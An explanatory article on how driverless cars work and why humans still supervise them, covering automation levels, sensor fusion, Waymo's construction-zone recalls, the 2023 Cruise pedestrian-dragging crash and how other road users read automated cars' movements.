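# Driverless cars and the human co-pilot: how autonomous vehicles work and why people still supervise them

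## What a human co-pilot does in a driverless car

A driverless car is a road vehicle that a computer drives. Cameras and other sensors detect the road and the traffic, software plans the car's next move, and powered controls turn the wheels and apply the brakes. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system. In a number of cities, driverless cars now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In most deployments, though, a person still watches over the car from the driver's seat, the passenger seat or a remote office, and steps in when something unusual happens. A human co-pilot is anyone who supervises an automated car in this way and can correct it.

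A robotaxi, or taxi with an automated driving system, is carrying a passenger across an American city when a double-parked van blocks its lane. The car could pass only by crossing the double yellow line into the oncoming lane, and the software can't determine whether that is allowed. The car stops and signals the company's operations centre. A person there can either drive it round the van remotely, using its cameras and something like a joystick, or send it instructions and leave the manoeuvre to the car. The blocked lane is an example given by Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the industry's standard vocabulary, in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

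How a person handles a van in the car's path depends on their role and seat. The owner of a private car that only helps with steering and speed is already watching the road and steers round the van. An employee at the wheel of a test car does the same. An employee in the passenger seat can see the van just as well but cannot reach the pedals, so they must use whatever stop button or other command the company has fitted, or call the office.

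Some cars drive themselves on motorways but may need a person to take over. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the standard that Wendling's committee helped to write, gives a motorway example similar to that of the van. The car meets a crash scene in a traffic jam and signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, and that person steers round the wreckage.

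### The driving task and its limits

The dynamic driving task is the standard's name for driving. It consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, recognising what is there and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn, indicators or gestures. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

The robotaxi behind the double-parked van can steer and brake, and its sensors have detected the van. But it has not determined that the van is parked rather than queuing, or that crossing the line is acceptable here. It therefore matters a great deal which part of the driving task the co-pilot has to supply, even though that part may be small.

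The signals and gestures on the list connect driverless cars to social robotics, which studies robots that follow social rules when dealing with people, for example in classrooms or care homes, and how people respond to them. A car in traffic can count as a social robot because pedestrians and other drivers read its speed, position and indicators as signs of what it will do next, and because it has to merge, give way and take turns according to shared rules.

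No system on sale or in service does all this everywhere. Each is designed to drive only on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. These and similar conditions make up its operational design domain. According to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, introduced in 2021, drove by itself only on some German and American motorways, in heavy traffic and good weather, at up to 95 km/h. A robotaxi's domain is typically a single city or part of one. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026), Shi, Wolf and colleagues treat remote staff as a way for driverless trips to continue beyond this domain, since researchers and companies accept that current systems cannot handle everything a human driver can.

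When a car cannot or should not continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which ISO/SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car with a fault may turn on its hazard lights, drive to the shoulder, park and call for help. Depending on the fault and the place, stopping in its own lane can also qualify, even if a robotaxi that does so blocks an ambulance.

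As a cruder backstop, the vehicle brakes to a controlled stop along its current path if the automated driving system fails completely or the person on standby never responds to a request to take over. The standard lists this separately as a failure mitigation strategy because the vehicle performs it, not the automated driving system.

### Who must notice a problem, and who must act

People in the industry commonly use the six SAE levels to describe driving automation, though they have argued about them since the levels first appeared in 2014. The levels are easier to follow in terms of who must notice a problem at each one and who must then act.

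At Level 0 the driver does both. Automatic emergency braking does not change this, because it intervenes only for a moment. At Level 1 a system takes over either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a set distance from the car ahead. At Level 2, partial automation, the system handles both steering and speed, but the driver must still notice and act, which is easy to forget when the car has held its lane for an hour. In the SAE International interview, Wendling gave the example of Super Cruise, a General Motors system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so if an object falls off the truck ahead, the driver has to see it and respond. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, you are still driving if the system is designed to require your attention.

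Level 3, conditional automation, splits the two duties. The system watches the road, and the person in the driver's seat may look away but must start driving when the system issues a takeover request. Under the standard, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The IEA reports that Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers ten seconds. Wendling went further, arguing that the car must deal with anything urgent by itself before it hands over, because it makes no sense to give someone the wheel in the middle of an emergency. This principle was already in German law by 2021. The person still has to notice a few problems. If a tyre bursts, for example, the standard says that the person on standby should feel it through the seat and take over.

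At Level 4 (high automation), the system must notice problems and respond to them within its operational design domain, and it must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Level 3 does not guarantee this. A Level 3 car may manage a safe stop where there is a clear shoulder, but it may not on a bridge without one. Level 5 has the same requirements as Level 4 but no domain limits, and the IEA does not expect such a car soon.

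Remote staff are hard to fit into this scheme. Wendling put a robotaxi at Level 3 if it needs a remote driver to get round the van, and at Level 4 if it needs only advice. But Shi and colleagues cite a more recent working group that describes a Level 4 car calling on a remote driver for one stretch of a trip and then continuing by itself. Taken literally, the two accounts conflict, but the standard's text suggests a way to reconcile them. It allows a Level 4 car to accept a human driver, in the car or remote, so long as the car could have reached a safe stop alone. On that reading, the robotaxi behind the van could still be Level 4 if it can stop safely when nobody in the operations centre answers.

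Carmakers also advertise "Level 2+", and the IEA uses the label for the more capable hands-free systems. Wendling rejected the label, arguing that a person in the driver's seat either has to watch the road or does not, and that a system that drives by itself "except sometimes it screws up" is Level 2.

A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. It also describes the role the design assigns to a person, whatever that person actually does. In an example from ISO/SAE International, someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. The levels therefore don't measure how well people perform their roles. The standard is voluntary, and governments write their own rules, such as the UN regulation reported by UN News (2026), which requires automated driving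 to at least match a competent human driver.

### The people who can step in

The table lists what the person in each role can see and do, and how quickly they can act. The times are approximate because they depend on the car's design and, for remote staff, on the connection.

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | The road, continuously | Steer, brake and accelerate at any moment | At once, often without a warning |
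| Person on standby (Level 3) | Possibly a book or a screen, then the takeover request and the road | Drive by hand, or bring the car to a stop | Within the time the car allows: at least several seconds |
| Safety operator at the wheel | The road, continuously, as a paid job | Everything a driver can do | At once |
| Safety operator in the passenger seat | The road, from the other side of the car | Give a stop command or use other special controls, if the company has fitted them; call for help | At once for a stop; no ordinary steering |
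| Remote assistant | Camera images and data from the car, usually after it has signalled a problem | Identify an object, approve a manoeuvre or suggest a path; the car does the driving | After the person has looked at the scene; too slow for a sudden hazard |
| Remote driver | Live video and data over a wireless link | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance | In real time, less the delay of the link |

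The supervising driver and the safety operator at the wheel have the same view and the same controls. They are best placed to prevent a crash when the car's system misses a hazard entirely, because they can act without a signal from the car. To do this, they have to watch the whole time, including the long stretches when nothing happens. The person on standby and the remote assistant do not have to watch constantly, so they depend on the system to detect when it needs help.

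Shi and colleagues distinguish a remote assistant from a remote driver by where the person's input enters the car's software. An assistant's input feeds into the car's picture of the road or its plan, and the car still does the driving, whereas a driver's input goes straight to the steering and brakes. A person using a steering wheel and pedals can therefore still be an assistant. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has stopped for a shadow it cannot identify. A remote worker would be assisting if they steered straight ahead to show that the way is clear, and the car used this as information without following the movements of the wheel.

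The distinction also affects safety. An assistant's advice can lead the car to disregard an object it had detected, and the car cannot reliably avoid a collision on its own outside its operational design domain. Shi and colleagues conclude that the assistant must then monitor the car continuously, which makes the job much more like a driver's.

### Where things stand in late 2026

By far the most common human co-pilot is an ordinary driver in a private car. The IEA estimates that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025, or tens of millions, had Level 2 systems, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. The person on standby in a Level 3 car has become rarer. Mercedes-Benz, the first company to offer a Level 3 system, dropped it from its latest model update in early 2026, and BMW reportedly plans to do the same. Level 3 cars need more backup equipment, which is expensive, and the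 rules differ from country to country. In China, however, two Level 3 models received their first local permits in 2025.

Robotaxis are few by comparison, but their number is growing fast. The IEA counted 8,000 in about 20 cities after the fleet more than doubled in 2025. In a newer count, *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (2026), the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES found nearly 6,000 in 14 American cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese cities in late October 2026. That is over 12,000 in the two countries, not including Europe or the Gulf.

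Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest American fleet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts it at roughly 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts it at up to 4,500. In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 vehicles on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026). Its rival WeRide had passed 1,800 by the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). City counts are harder to compare. 虎嗅网 reports that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was in 30 cities by October, while DIGITIMES counts six in all of China, presumably because the larger figure includes foreign cities and smaller operations.

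None of these fleet totals separates cars with no staff inside from cars that still carry a safety operator, so the number of unaccompanied robotaxis may be well below 12,000. Waymo's expansion shows how cars move from the second group to the first. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that in July the company was preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By 2 September it had begun to open driverless rides to the public in all of these cities except Las Vegas. That brought its service to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

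Baidu's cars also run with nobody at the wheel, and Uber users in Dubai have been able to book them since August, according to Leggett's *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) describes a first-time rider in Beijing's Yizhuang district, where Baidu and Pony.ai both operate, in a car with an empty driver's seat. The article calls such scenes commonplace there.

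Elsewhere the change is partial. Pony.ai opened a commercial service in Zagreb in April 2026. Its fully driverless rides there began in September and are for invited passengers, which suggests everyone else still travels with an employee aboard. Tesla's robotaxis operate in Austin, Dallas and Houston, but as of June they ran with nobody in the driver's seat in only some areas, according to 吳 (2026), in *機器人計程車全球競速*.

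On 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in limited areas of Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. The American road safety regulator responded that it was evaluating the situation, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a Cybercab stops behind a double-parked van, nobody inside can steer round it.

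## How sensors, software and mechanical controls drive the car

A robotaxi is travelling along a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A cyclist 47 metres ahead is riding close to the kerb in the same direction at half that speed. A van is parked 40 metres beyond the cyclist. In seven seconds, when the car is 12 metres behind, the cyclist will move into the car's lane to pass the van.

To avoid hitting a cyclist, a driverless car has to detect them, estimate where they are going, choose a path and speed, and operate the steering and brakes. Engineers often call this the sense-decide-act chain. The car repeats it many times a second. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early error can carry through later steps even when they work as designed. The person supervising the car has to catch any errors in the chain.

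### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from each direction. Only the camera can read the words on a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer how far away a cyclist is from the cyclist's apparent size, the point where the wheels meet the road, or the difference between two views. The error grows with distance. Low sun can wash out the picture, and mud on the lens can hide part of it.

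Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. It also measures speed, because movement towards or away from the car shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect). Darkness does not affect it, and rain and fog affect it little. But its picture is coarse, and a van's much stronger echo can hide a cyclist next to it. The Doppler shift also contains almost no information about sideways movement, such as a swerve.

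Lidar times pulses of laser light in the same way. A pulse takes about 0.31 millionths of a second to reach the cyclist at 47 metres and come back. Many pulses sent in different directions produce a cloud of points that shows the shape and position of the cyclist and the van, by day or night. Fog, heavy rain and spray scatter the light, very dark surfaces reflect little of it, and glass can send it in another direction. Fewer pulses hit distant objects, so a cyclist far down the road may appear as only a few points.

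### Combining two measurements

Suppose the camera software puts the cyclist at 50 metres, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the lidar puts them at 47 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The standard deviation describes the typical size of the error. A plain average would give 48.5 metres, which makes no sense when one instrument is ten times as precise as the other. Inverse-variance weighting instead gives each reading a weight of one divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

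Camera weight: 1 / 5² = 0.04

Lidar weight: 1 / 0.5² = 4

Combined distance: (0.04 × 50 + 4 × 47) / (0.04 + 4) = 190 / 4.04 ≈ 47.03 m

Combined standard deviation: √(1 / 4.04) ≈ 0.50 m

The camera contributes about 1% of the combined estimate, so it barely improves on the lidar alone. It is still useful because it can identify the cyclist and works when the lidar does not. The Kalman filter, a standard method for following a moving object, relies on the same arithmetic. It predicts the cyclist's current position, then combines that prediction with the new reading, giving more weight to the less uncertain one.

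The method assumes that both readings are of the same object at the same moment, that neither is consistently too high or too low, that their errors are independent, and that the stated standard deviations are right. If the camera software wrongly reported a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the combined distance would move to 48.5 metres, which is a worse estimate, but its stated uncertainty would fall to 0.35 metres. A consistency check could catch this, because two readings with standard deviations of 0.5 metres should rarely differ by three metres.

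An error that both sensors share is harder to catch. The car is closing on the cyclist at 5 metres per second, so if both sensors use a clock that is 0.2 seconds off, both distances can be wrong by a metre in the same direction. The combined distance is then wrong by a metre too, but the stated uncertainty is still 0.50 metres and the two readings agree as well as before. A third sensor on the same clock would reduce the stated uncertainty without reducing the error.

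The formula only averages distances, so it also doesn't help when the software puts an object in the wrong class. If the software labels the cyclist as a bollard, the estimated distance is still 47.03 metres, but the later steps will treat the cyclist as stationary.

### From a position to a plan

The sensors locate the cyclist relative to the car, so the car must also know its own position. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres among tall buildings, more than the width of a lane. Many robotaxis therefore compare what their sensors detect with a detailed stored map, and use wheel and motion sensors to estimate their position between matches. This step is called localisation. The map also shows lanes, crossings and places where the car may stop, but roadworks can make it out of date overnight.

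Detection software draws a box around each object and classifies it. Tracking software links the boxes over time, so the car registers one cyclist with a speed and direction instead of a series of unrelated cyclists. It must also keep track of objects that pass out of view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one of two recalls Waymo filed in November 2026 followed a collision. The robotaxi had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, whose instruction to stop still applied.

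Prediction software then estimates how likely the cyclist is to do each of several things, which might include swinging out, braking behind the van or mounting the pavement. If the cyclist glances over a shoulder or holds out an arm, the software should rate swinging out as more likely.

The planner compares possible paths and speeds, scoring them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. In this case, the car could slow down and follow the cyclist, or move over and pass if the next lane is clear. Slowing from 10 metres per second to the cyclist's 5, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, takes 2.5 seconds, during which the car gains about 6 metres on the cyclist. If the car starts slowing when the cyclist swings out 12 metres ahead, about 6 metres remain. If it starts one second later, less than one metre would remain, so it has to brake hard instead. A good prediction lets the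 planner act before the swerve, which is why much of the difficulty of automated driving lies in prediction.

### Steering, brakes and their backups

The planner outputs a path and a speed. A controller converts them into a steering angle, a braking force and a motor torque, then measures what the car did and corrects any deviation from the plan. Electric motors turn the steering, a brake unit builds pressure without a foot on the pedal, and power electronics set the drive motor's torque.

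In an ordinary car, the driver's muscles are the backup. If the power steering fails, the wheel becomes heavy, but the driver can still turn it. A car with no driver needs a second way to steer, a second way to brake, and a second computer that can at least bring it to a stop. These backups need their own power supplies and wiring, because if both brake units ran on one battery, its failure would disable both.

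Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, ranked faults by how much driving ability they left the car, according to a filing with a California regulator that included a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). With a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. If a fault put its driving ability at risk, it pulled over and parked. If it lost part of its main driving system, the secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it clear of places such as junctions. If it lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its own lane.

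A ranking like this covers things that break, so it misses cases where the software labels a cyclist as a bollard. The car drives on at full speed even though both brake circuits work and the backup computer is ready.

### One network or several, and lidar or cameras alone

The modules described so far are separate, so engineers can inspect the data passed between them. If the car drives too close to the cyclist, they can check whether it misclassified the cyclist, predicted the cyclist's movement poorly or scored the possible paths badly. The drawback is that each module passes on only a summary. If that summary represents the cyclist as a box with a speed, it may omit a slight wobble in the front wheel.

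The alternative is one large neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. It learns by adjusting its internal values until its output is close to a target, such as what good human drivers did in the same situation. The network can use the wobble even if no engineer thought of it. But when it makes a mistake, there may be no label or forecast to check, and a correction for cyclists can change its behaviour in other situations. Developers also combine the two approaches, for example by training the steps together while keeping readable intermediate outputs, or by checking the network's path against fixed rules.

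The industry calls the single network "end-to-end", but the term can also describe a network that handles only one step. Cruise had separate systems for prediction and planning and still called its prediction model "end-to-end", meaning that one network did all of the prediction.

Developers also disagree over sensors. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, whereas Tesla relies on cameras. There is a reasonable case for using only cameras, since they are cheap and people manage to drive with two eyes. Relying on cameras is also less of a handicap at short range, because when software works out distance from two camera views, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. An error of 5 metres at 50 metres shrinks to about 0.3 metres at 12 metres. However, low sun or darkness can affect several cameras at once, and a camera-only car then has no other kind of sensor to fall back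 on. Lidar and radar fail for other reasons, and the weighting formula assumes this independence.

Comparing the two companies' crash totals would not settle this, because their cars also differ in where they drive, how fast, and whether an employee is aboard. In any case, more accurate distance measurements only help with measurement errors. Waymo's cars drove into motorway construction zones in 2026 even though they had lidar, radar and cameras.

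### Why unusual cases persist

Suppose a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis drives a total of a million kilometres a day, and an odd event, such as a cyclist towing a kayak, happens once in ten million kilometres. The fleet will encounter it about every ten days, but a training set of a million kilometres will probably not contain a single example. If there are a thousand kinds of event that rare, the fleet will encounter about a hundred such events every day.

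Developers can search their recordings for rare events, stage them on a test track or simulate them. These methods help with events that somebody has thought of.

A network could in principle handle unfamiliar scenes by detecting when its labels are unreliable. This requires well-calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of the objects it labels "cyclist" with 90% confidence are cyclists. Calibration on familiar scenes does not guarantee calibration on strange ones. A simple classifier divides 100% among the classes on its list, so it has to assign a cyclist with a kayak to one of those classes, and may give that class a high score. This matters a great deal for remote assistance, because a high score on a wrong label won't prompt the car to call for help.

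Other failures begin at the edge of the operational design domain. In a May 2026 recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. In such cases the sensors work, but the car responds wrongly. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on where its cars could operate and update their maps. This was probably the right first step, but it made the domain smaller without improving how the cars handle floods.

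### Closed ramps and construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a motorway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. These dates and numbers come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

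The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, as saying the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or both. Failing to recognise a closure is a perception problem, which better training data or an updated map may help fix. If a car detects the cones but drives between them because its planner scored another hazard as worse, the problem is in planning, and no sensor can fix it. The filing does not break down the thirteen entries by cause.

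The Phoenix closures were also planned in advance. In principle, somebody could have marked the ramp as closed on the car's map that morning, and the car could have avoided the closures without recognising any signs. How well a car handles rare cases depends partly on how well the company keeps up with the road authority's schedule.

The first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, promised software improvements but gave few details. The amended version of 2 July was more specific. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also made operational changes to keep cars out of planned roadworks, and gave remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered a zone. Its cars began returning to motorways on 25 June, and by 29 June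 every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

It did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked as closed with cones.

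California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's motorways starting 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the entries had recurred after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco while officers were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped motorway driving nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, including its newer sixth-generation system. At the end of November, its only remedy was to keep the cars off motorways.

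Waymo says that none of the eleven closed-lane entries in the autumn caused a collision or an injury. The people most at risk were road workers on foot. Eleven entries are too few to show that the risk was low. Even if each had carried a one-in-five risk of a collision, there would be about a 9% chance that none of the eleven would cause one.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had already criticised Waymo's response in the spring. He argued that a company with safety as its top priority would have started investigating in depth on 11 April, after the first car, instead of waiting for more. He counted this as the third time that a quick fix by Waymo had led to further incidents and a recall, after flooded roads and stopped school buses. Waymo calls its recalls standard steps in refining the technology as it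 takes on more complex driving. That is partly fair, since nobody can fix a rare failure before it has happened. But the autumn entries support Koopman, because by then Waymo had known about the failure for months and had released a fix.

### When a safe stop caused harm

In 2023, Cruise's driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in San Francisco. At 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty one was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The lights changed, both cars pulled away, and a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what followed from Exponent's analysis and an investigation that Cruise commissioned from a law firm. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents show the company in the best possible light.

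As the woman walked across the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her, and its driver later fled.

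The robotaxi reached her 2.9 seconds after that first impact. In between, its software lost track of her, found her again and lost her again. She entered its lane about 6.5 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before the collision. Braking immediately would have prevented it, but the car sent the brake command half a second later and hit her at about 30 km/h.

A human driver might have done better. Exponent's review of the research found that drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. No driver could have reacted within 0.78 seconds to the pedestrian entering the lane. But a driver who saw the Nissan hit her would have had 2.9 seconds, which might have been just enough, and some drivers would have slowed as soon as they saw a pedestrian stranded in the next lane. After the crash, Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through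 an impact like this, and the phrase "insane hypothetical" came up in their discussions.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later. The software was carrying out a pull-over, a manoeuvre Cruise had designed to move a car out of active traffic after a collision and bring it to a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found three errors behind this decision. The software had the wrong location for the woman, for the point of impact on the car, and for the car itself. It had registered a side collision, for which a pull-over may be reasonable. The car's bodywork had blocked much of the lidar's view of the woman just before the impact.

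As Cruise intended, its collision software treated any unidentified object as a vulnerable road user, so it did not have to classify the woman correctly to treat her as a person. This precaution did not help, because the software also needed her location.

The car dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h. Her legs were in view of one of its side cameras the whole time. The car stopped only after one of its wheels spun because her body was resisting its movement. The software misclassified this as a loss of driving ability and dropped to a lower level in Cruise's ranking of faults, and the car slowed to a halt. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

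California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The authorities complained that the company had not told them plainly about the dragging, and Cruise acknowledged that its staff had not explained it in their first meetings. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November, and General Motors later shut down the robotaxi service.

Cruise had a reason to make its cars pull over, since it had been heavily criticized for cars that stopped and blocked streets. Koopman accepts that clearing the lane quickly is desirable, but argues that a car should not move after a collision until everyone nearby has been located, including anyone underneath it. He recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance.

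That night, staff at Cruise's remote centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. An alert employee at the wheel would have felt the impact and could have kept a foot on the brake.

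## Driving as social behaviour among other road users

Drivers make agreements with other road users all day, mostly without noticing. When a cyclist looks over a shoulder and the driver behind slows down, for example, the two have agreed who goes first. A driverless car has to take part in these agreements too. In *The Trouble with Autopilots*, Brown and Laurier (2017) studied how well early automated cars managed this and how the people around them interpreted the cars' movements.

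*The Social Life of Autonomous Cars* (Brown, 2017) uses public videos because companies kept their test results private. The 93 YouTube clips last 10.5 hours in total and were filmed in the United States, Canada, Hong Kong and five European countries. Most show Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Nine clips, totalling only 11 minutes, show Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's.

The method comes from the study of conversation. Researchers replay a few seconds of film many times and write down what each person did, in order. They work out what a movement meant to other people by looking at how those people responded. For example, if a driver pulls out after another car hesitates, that driver probably took the hesitation as a chance to go. *Walking with Robots* (2026), which applies similar methods to robots in a transit space, aims for depth instead of breadth and does not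 try to evaluate the robots.

### Movements that other drivers misread

Autopilot drove without incident for most of the footage, but not in one clip from a busy highway. A Tesla is in the right-hand lane when a pickup truck starts to merge ahead of it, and the Tesla's driver signals left to make room. The driver of a silver car in the left lane sees the indicator and stops accelerating, which opens a gap. When Autopilot stays in its lane, the silver car's driver takes this as a refusal and speeds up again. Autopilot only then moves across, cutting in front of the silver car.

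Brown calls this doubly rude because the Tesla seemed to turn down a favour and then take it anyway. Brown also told Stockholm University that such lane changes can be dangerous. The supervising driver could have steered into the gap as soon as it opened, but left the manoeuvre to Autopilot.

In another clip, which drew laughter when a Google engineer showed it at a conference, a driver squeezes a red car between two Google cars near a junction. The second Google car had left a gap to keep a safe distance. Brown suggests the driver may have read the gap as an invitation, though they may also have been forcing their way in.

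At an American four-way stop, everyone has to stop, and whoever arrives first normally goes first. Drivers creep forward to show they are about to go. In a third clip, a Google car arrives just before a white car on the cross street and edges forward, but not far enough. The other driver takes this for hesitation and goes. The Google car brakes abruptly, and the driver behind it has to stop quickly too.

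Brown still saw this problem when filming later in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes cars that wait a long time at four-way stops, set off at the same time as another road user and then stop again.

### How a wave can expire

Drivers communicate through their speed, lane position and indicators, the gaps they leave and the way they stop. Brown (2024) writes in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that people combine such elements to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. The meaning depends on the setting. A two-car gap is ordinary following distance on a moving road, but it can be an offer in a queue at a junction.

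Much of the social side of driving depends on guessing what other road users intend. When researchers asked drivers on the Athens ring road to comment aloud on the traffic, 360 of their 929 remarks were about social behaviour. In 90 of those, drivers anticipated what someone else meant to do. One driver kept an eye on a car coming up fast behind in case the person in it wanted to change lanes.

Gaze and gesture help when movement alone leaves road users unsure. A pedestrian who makes eye contact with a driver knows that the driver has seen them, which is why the City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) offered residents advice on sharing the road with cars that have nobody to make eye contact with.

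Gestures are harder to interpret than they look. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) reports a later study by Brown and two colleagues, who analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 videos. In one video, a family of four waits to cross a residential street where there is no crossing. An automated car slows and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, the car starts too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is self-driving.

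At first, the wave meant that the car should go. But the car stood still for several seconds, so the family reasonably concluded that it was letting them cross, and the wave no longer applied. Software that recognised the gesture perfectly but responded 11 seconds late would have made the same mistake.

A police officer's signal can remain in force after the gesture ends. An officer who holds up a palm and then turns to another lane still expects drivers in the first lane to wait, even if a lorry briefly hides the officer. The signal may apply to only one lane, and it overrides a green light, though a bystander making the same gesture may not have that authority. To respond correctly, the car has to keep track of who gave the signal, to whom, and whether anything has cancelled it.

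Stopping whenever the software cannot determine what to do does not solve the problem. Hannah Pelikan, a Linköping University researcher who spent a long period riding in and filming self-driving shuttle buses, told Stockholm University that a sudden stop can confuse and frustrate other people even when it is technically the safest choice. If someone makes room for a bus and the bus doesn't use it, they have to work out whether it is waiting for them or has broken down.

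### What the footage says about crash risk

These videos show that certain misunderstandings happen and how they unfold, but not how often, because people choose what to film and upload. An enthusiast may post a flawless trip, or the one moment when the car did something odd. There is also no comparable sample of human drivers at the same junctions, and much of the software in the clips is out of date.

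Even a random sample of this size would reveal little about crashes. A rough estimate for the Netherlands is 1.5 accidents, including minor ones, per 100,000 encounters between road users. If the cars in the 10.5 hours of footage encountered another road user every ten seconds, they would have had 3,780 encounters. Drivers with the Dutch accident rate would have about 0.06 accidents in that many encounters. Even if the automated cars were ten times as dangerous, the expected number would be below 0.6, and the footage would more likely than not show no accidents.

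In 68 of the 115 collisions reported in California between 2014 and 2019 for cars driving in automated mode, the automated car was hit from behind. Unexpected braking by the automated cars could explain this pattern. But a careless driver can also hit a car that is waiting normally at a red light, so the count does not show how many of these collisions began with a driver misreading the automated car's movements.

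### Readable motion and external displays

Engineers can try to make the car's ordinary movements easier to read. The planner can brake early and gently for a pedestrian, so that the car is visibly slowing while still some way off. It can move towards the kerb before letting an oncoming car through a narrow gap, or creep forward at a four-way stop. No one has to learn a new signal, but the timing and size of the movement have to be right. The Google car in the clip edged forward, but the driver of the white car still read the movement as hesitation.

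A more assertive car that creeps further into the junction will get its turn more often, but it will also be further out when somebody fails to give way. However, Brown warns that drivers may learn to cut off a car that always yields, which could increase the risk of a collision.

The other approach is to add lights or a display to the outside of the car. A light bar might pulse while the car is yielding, or a panel might show a written message. These signals could replace some of what people learn from a driver's face. They could also show what the car's motion doesn't make clear, such as whether a stationary car is about to move.

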